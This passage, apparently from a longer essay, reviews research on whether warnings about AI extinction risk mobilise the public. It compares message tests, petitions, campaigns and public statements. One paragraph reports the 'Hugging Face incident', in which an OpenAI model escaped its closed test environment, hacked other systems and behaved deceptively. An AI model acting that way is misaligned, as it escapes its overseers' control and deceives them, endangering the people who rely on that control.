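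In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

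This method only ranks messages, so it can't show whether the extinction warnings persuaded anyone. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 would still have to call some the least persuasive. People are also not very good at predicting what they will do. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

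Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned to show people different harms from AI and then offer them a real action, such as signing a petition. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, reports that on an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

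More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. But the post doesn't report how many signed after reading about extinction, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that the extinction message persuaded only a seventh as many people as the environmental message did. The ranking is still the best evidence against Alexander's prediction, at least for British people who read a short text.

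The reason extinction messages persuade so poorly is less clear. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and don't relate to dangers unlike any they have experienced. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that any of this happens with AI. A simpler explanation may be that people don't believe the warning.

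Another survey seems to point the other way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, Americans rated "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons *not* to develop advanced AI. The results are compatible, because the end of humanity can be an obvious reason to think AI might be a bad idea without being enough to get people to a protest.

### Campaigning on something else

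Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children instead, and then directing public pressure towards laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, a law that makes companies test AI systems before release might begin as a response to chatbots that encouraged suicide and later help catch more dangerous systems.

There is some precedent in Britain. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful posts that Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covered much more than children and Instagram, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

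But the researchers accept that campaigns like this can stop at a shallow measure, such as an age limit. Someone who joined to save their job may also be satisfied by a generous government income, which would do nothing to prevent extinction. This is MacAskill's worry about promoting the means instead of the goal, and here the means is even further from the goal. Someone who joined because they feared death would at least want the risk of death to fall.

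*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project did not go ahead. The local campaign plainly achieved more, but marching takes much more effort than signing a petition, so the numbers don't show which cause people cared about more.

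The post also claims that concern has fallen amid talk of extinction. It cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two members of Trippenbach's group work, to show that worry about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that this worry has held steady at around 60%. Unless the two sets of figures refer to different questions, one of them must be wrong.

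### When something happens

Participants in message tests read about a danger that hasn't happened yet. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious was testing scripts about AI on small groups of American conservatives and liberals when a real incident interrupted the tests. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes both rounds.

In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, the full story of the "Hugging Face incident" came out. An OpenAI model had escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, and participants began to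 find catastrophe plausible. Most hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. So we can't attribute the whole improvement to the incident. But the result supports the simple explanation that warnings about extinction usually fail because listeners think they are science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which they say frightened people partly because many viewers remembered bombed cities.

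Engagious also found that participants supported the policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests for dangerous systems, a way to switch AI off in a crisis, and tighter controls on exporting chips. So support for a law isn't evidence that someone accepts the argument about extinction, and a campaign may not need them to.

The participants were also sceptical about the benefits of AI. They heard a script in favour of faster development, but many didn't believe its claims about health and longevity. They could therefore support strict rules without thinking they were giving up any cures. Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence early is aimed at people who believe AI will produce those cures. If it begins to do so, the same participants might give different answers.

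An even bigger change in attention came in September 2026, and again no campaign had planned it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%.

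Others had already given estimates similar to Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, had said 10–20%, and Musk had said up to 20%. This time the warning came with a resignation, from inside a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. AI had also become far more capable over the previous year. Axios compared the estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Nanda had used planes to make nearly the same point in 2022.

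This doesn't show that Alexander's framing finally worked. Coxon's accusation was about recklessness as well as death, since gambling with other people's lives is wrong even if they survive. The framing may have mattered, but people had heard "AI could kill everyone" for years without reacting like this. The experiments were done before the autumn's news or on people who hadn't heard it, so they don't show that the warning can never mobilise people either.

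### What the public statements assume

Campaigners have chosen different messages. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement on extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence that October. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes a statement that the British group ControlAI has been asking members of Parliament to sign since December 2024. Trade unions, religious organisations and AI safety groups have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

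| Text | What its supporters want | What they think is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Priority for reducing the risk | Human survival |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An international ban on building superintelligence | The lives of everyone on Earth |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban until it is safe and the public agrees | Work, freedom, dignity, control and perhaps survival |
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | Security and survival |
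| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Humans in charge of AI | Human control |

Of the campaigns, the Center for AI Safety's asked for the least. Its statement, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Both longtermists and people who care only about those now alive can sign it. Signing commits them to the view that extinction is bad and that more should be done to prevent it, but not to spending any particular sum or giving up anything that AI might offer.

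That helps to explain why hundreds of AI researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. They could sign it and keep building more powerful systems without contradicting themselves. Some members of the public still disagree with it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing AI with other major threats may provoke a backlash, though its data don't show that this is happening.

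Yudkowsky and Soares ask for far more but still need very little moral theory. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the superintelligence will kill everyone. If they are right, nobody alive gains from building it, and even Bostrom's simplest model would rule out launching it.

Their argument is much less complete for a reader who puts the risk at 10%. At that estimate, Bostrom's model would favour launching with little or no delay. The reader then needs another reason to support a ban, such as concern for future generations or the belief that nobody may take such a risk without asking everyone else. The title "Everyone Dies" doesn't supply one. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that it is a good slogan because it reminds people of death so directly, but they didn't test it.

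The Future of Life Institute's signatories do give another reason. They want superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition would apply even if every expert were satisfied, so the signatories, like Häggström, make consent part of their case. This gives people a reason to object to a 10% risk, or even a 1% risk, without any theory about the value of future lives.

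The signatories also accept that AI tools could greatly improve health and prosperity. By asking for a ban on superintelligence, they show they are willing to give up some of those benefits, at least for a while. But they don't say how many deaths from curable diseases would be acceptable while the public decides. Someone who agreed with their whole statement could still ask for the ban to end as soon as a cure for cancer depended on ending it.

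*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* focuses even less on extinction. Its supporters want to keep "humans in charge", so they also object to futures where people survive but lose control. The phrase has attracted an unusual coalition, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. They may not want humans in charge for the same reasons. A teacher may want to keep control of the classroom, while PauseAI may be worried about human survival. They could easily disagree about an AI system that made better medical decisions than any doctor.

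### Signatures and laws

ControlAI's campaign statement names extinction, and in it the group asks for binding regulation, so the campaign is a useful test of what agreement on words can achieve. By May 2026, ControlAI reported 125 signatories from several parties. Two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in the Commons had followed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a team of three people with persuading most of the signatories, though its author thinks extinction is the wrong subject for the general public.

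The extinction message may have worked better on Members of Parliament than on people in the experiments because ControlAI's staff briefed the members, while the people in the experiments read a short text. We also don't know how many members would have signed a statement about jobs. A debate doesn't change the law, and the government's promised AI bill had stalled despite all the signatures.

The American response to the September warnings was similar. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition for binding federal safety laws, gathered 29,455 signatures, about sixteen times as many as the petition against the data centre in Pennsylvania, although Care2 could collect signatures nationwide. The petition's organisers complained that Congress had done almost nothing. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and the Speaker of the House,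 Mike Johnson, said Congress shouldn't rush to regulate, but Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence.

The companies' leaders sounded more alarmed than most politicians. Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within days. Care2 complained that the companies wanted to regulate themselves, using evaluators they chose. An executive can sincerely want the industry to slow down and still refuse to go first, because a company that slows down alone bears the whole loss while its competitors carry on.
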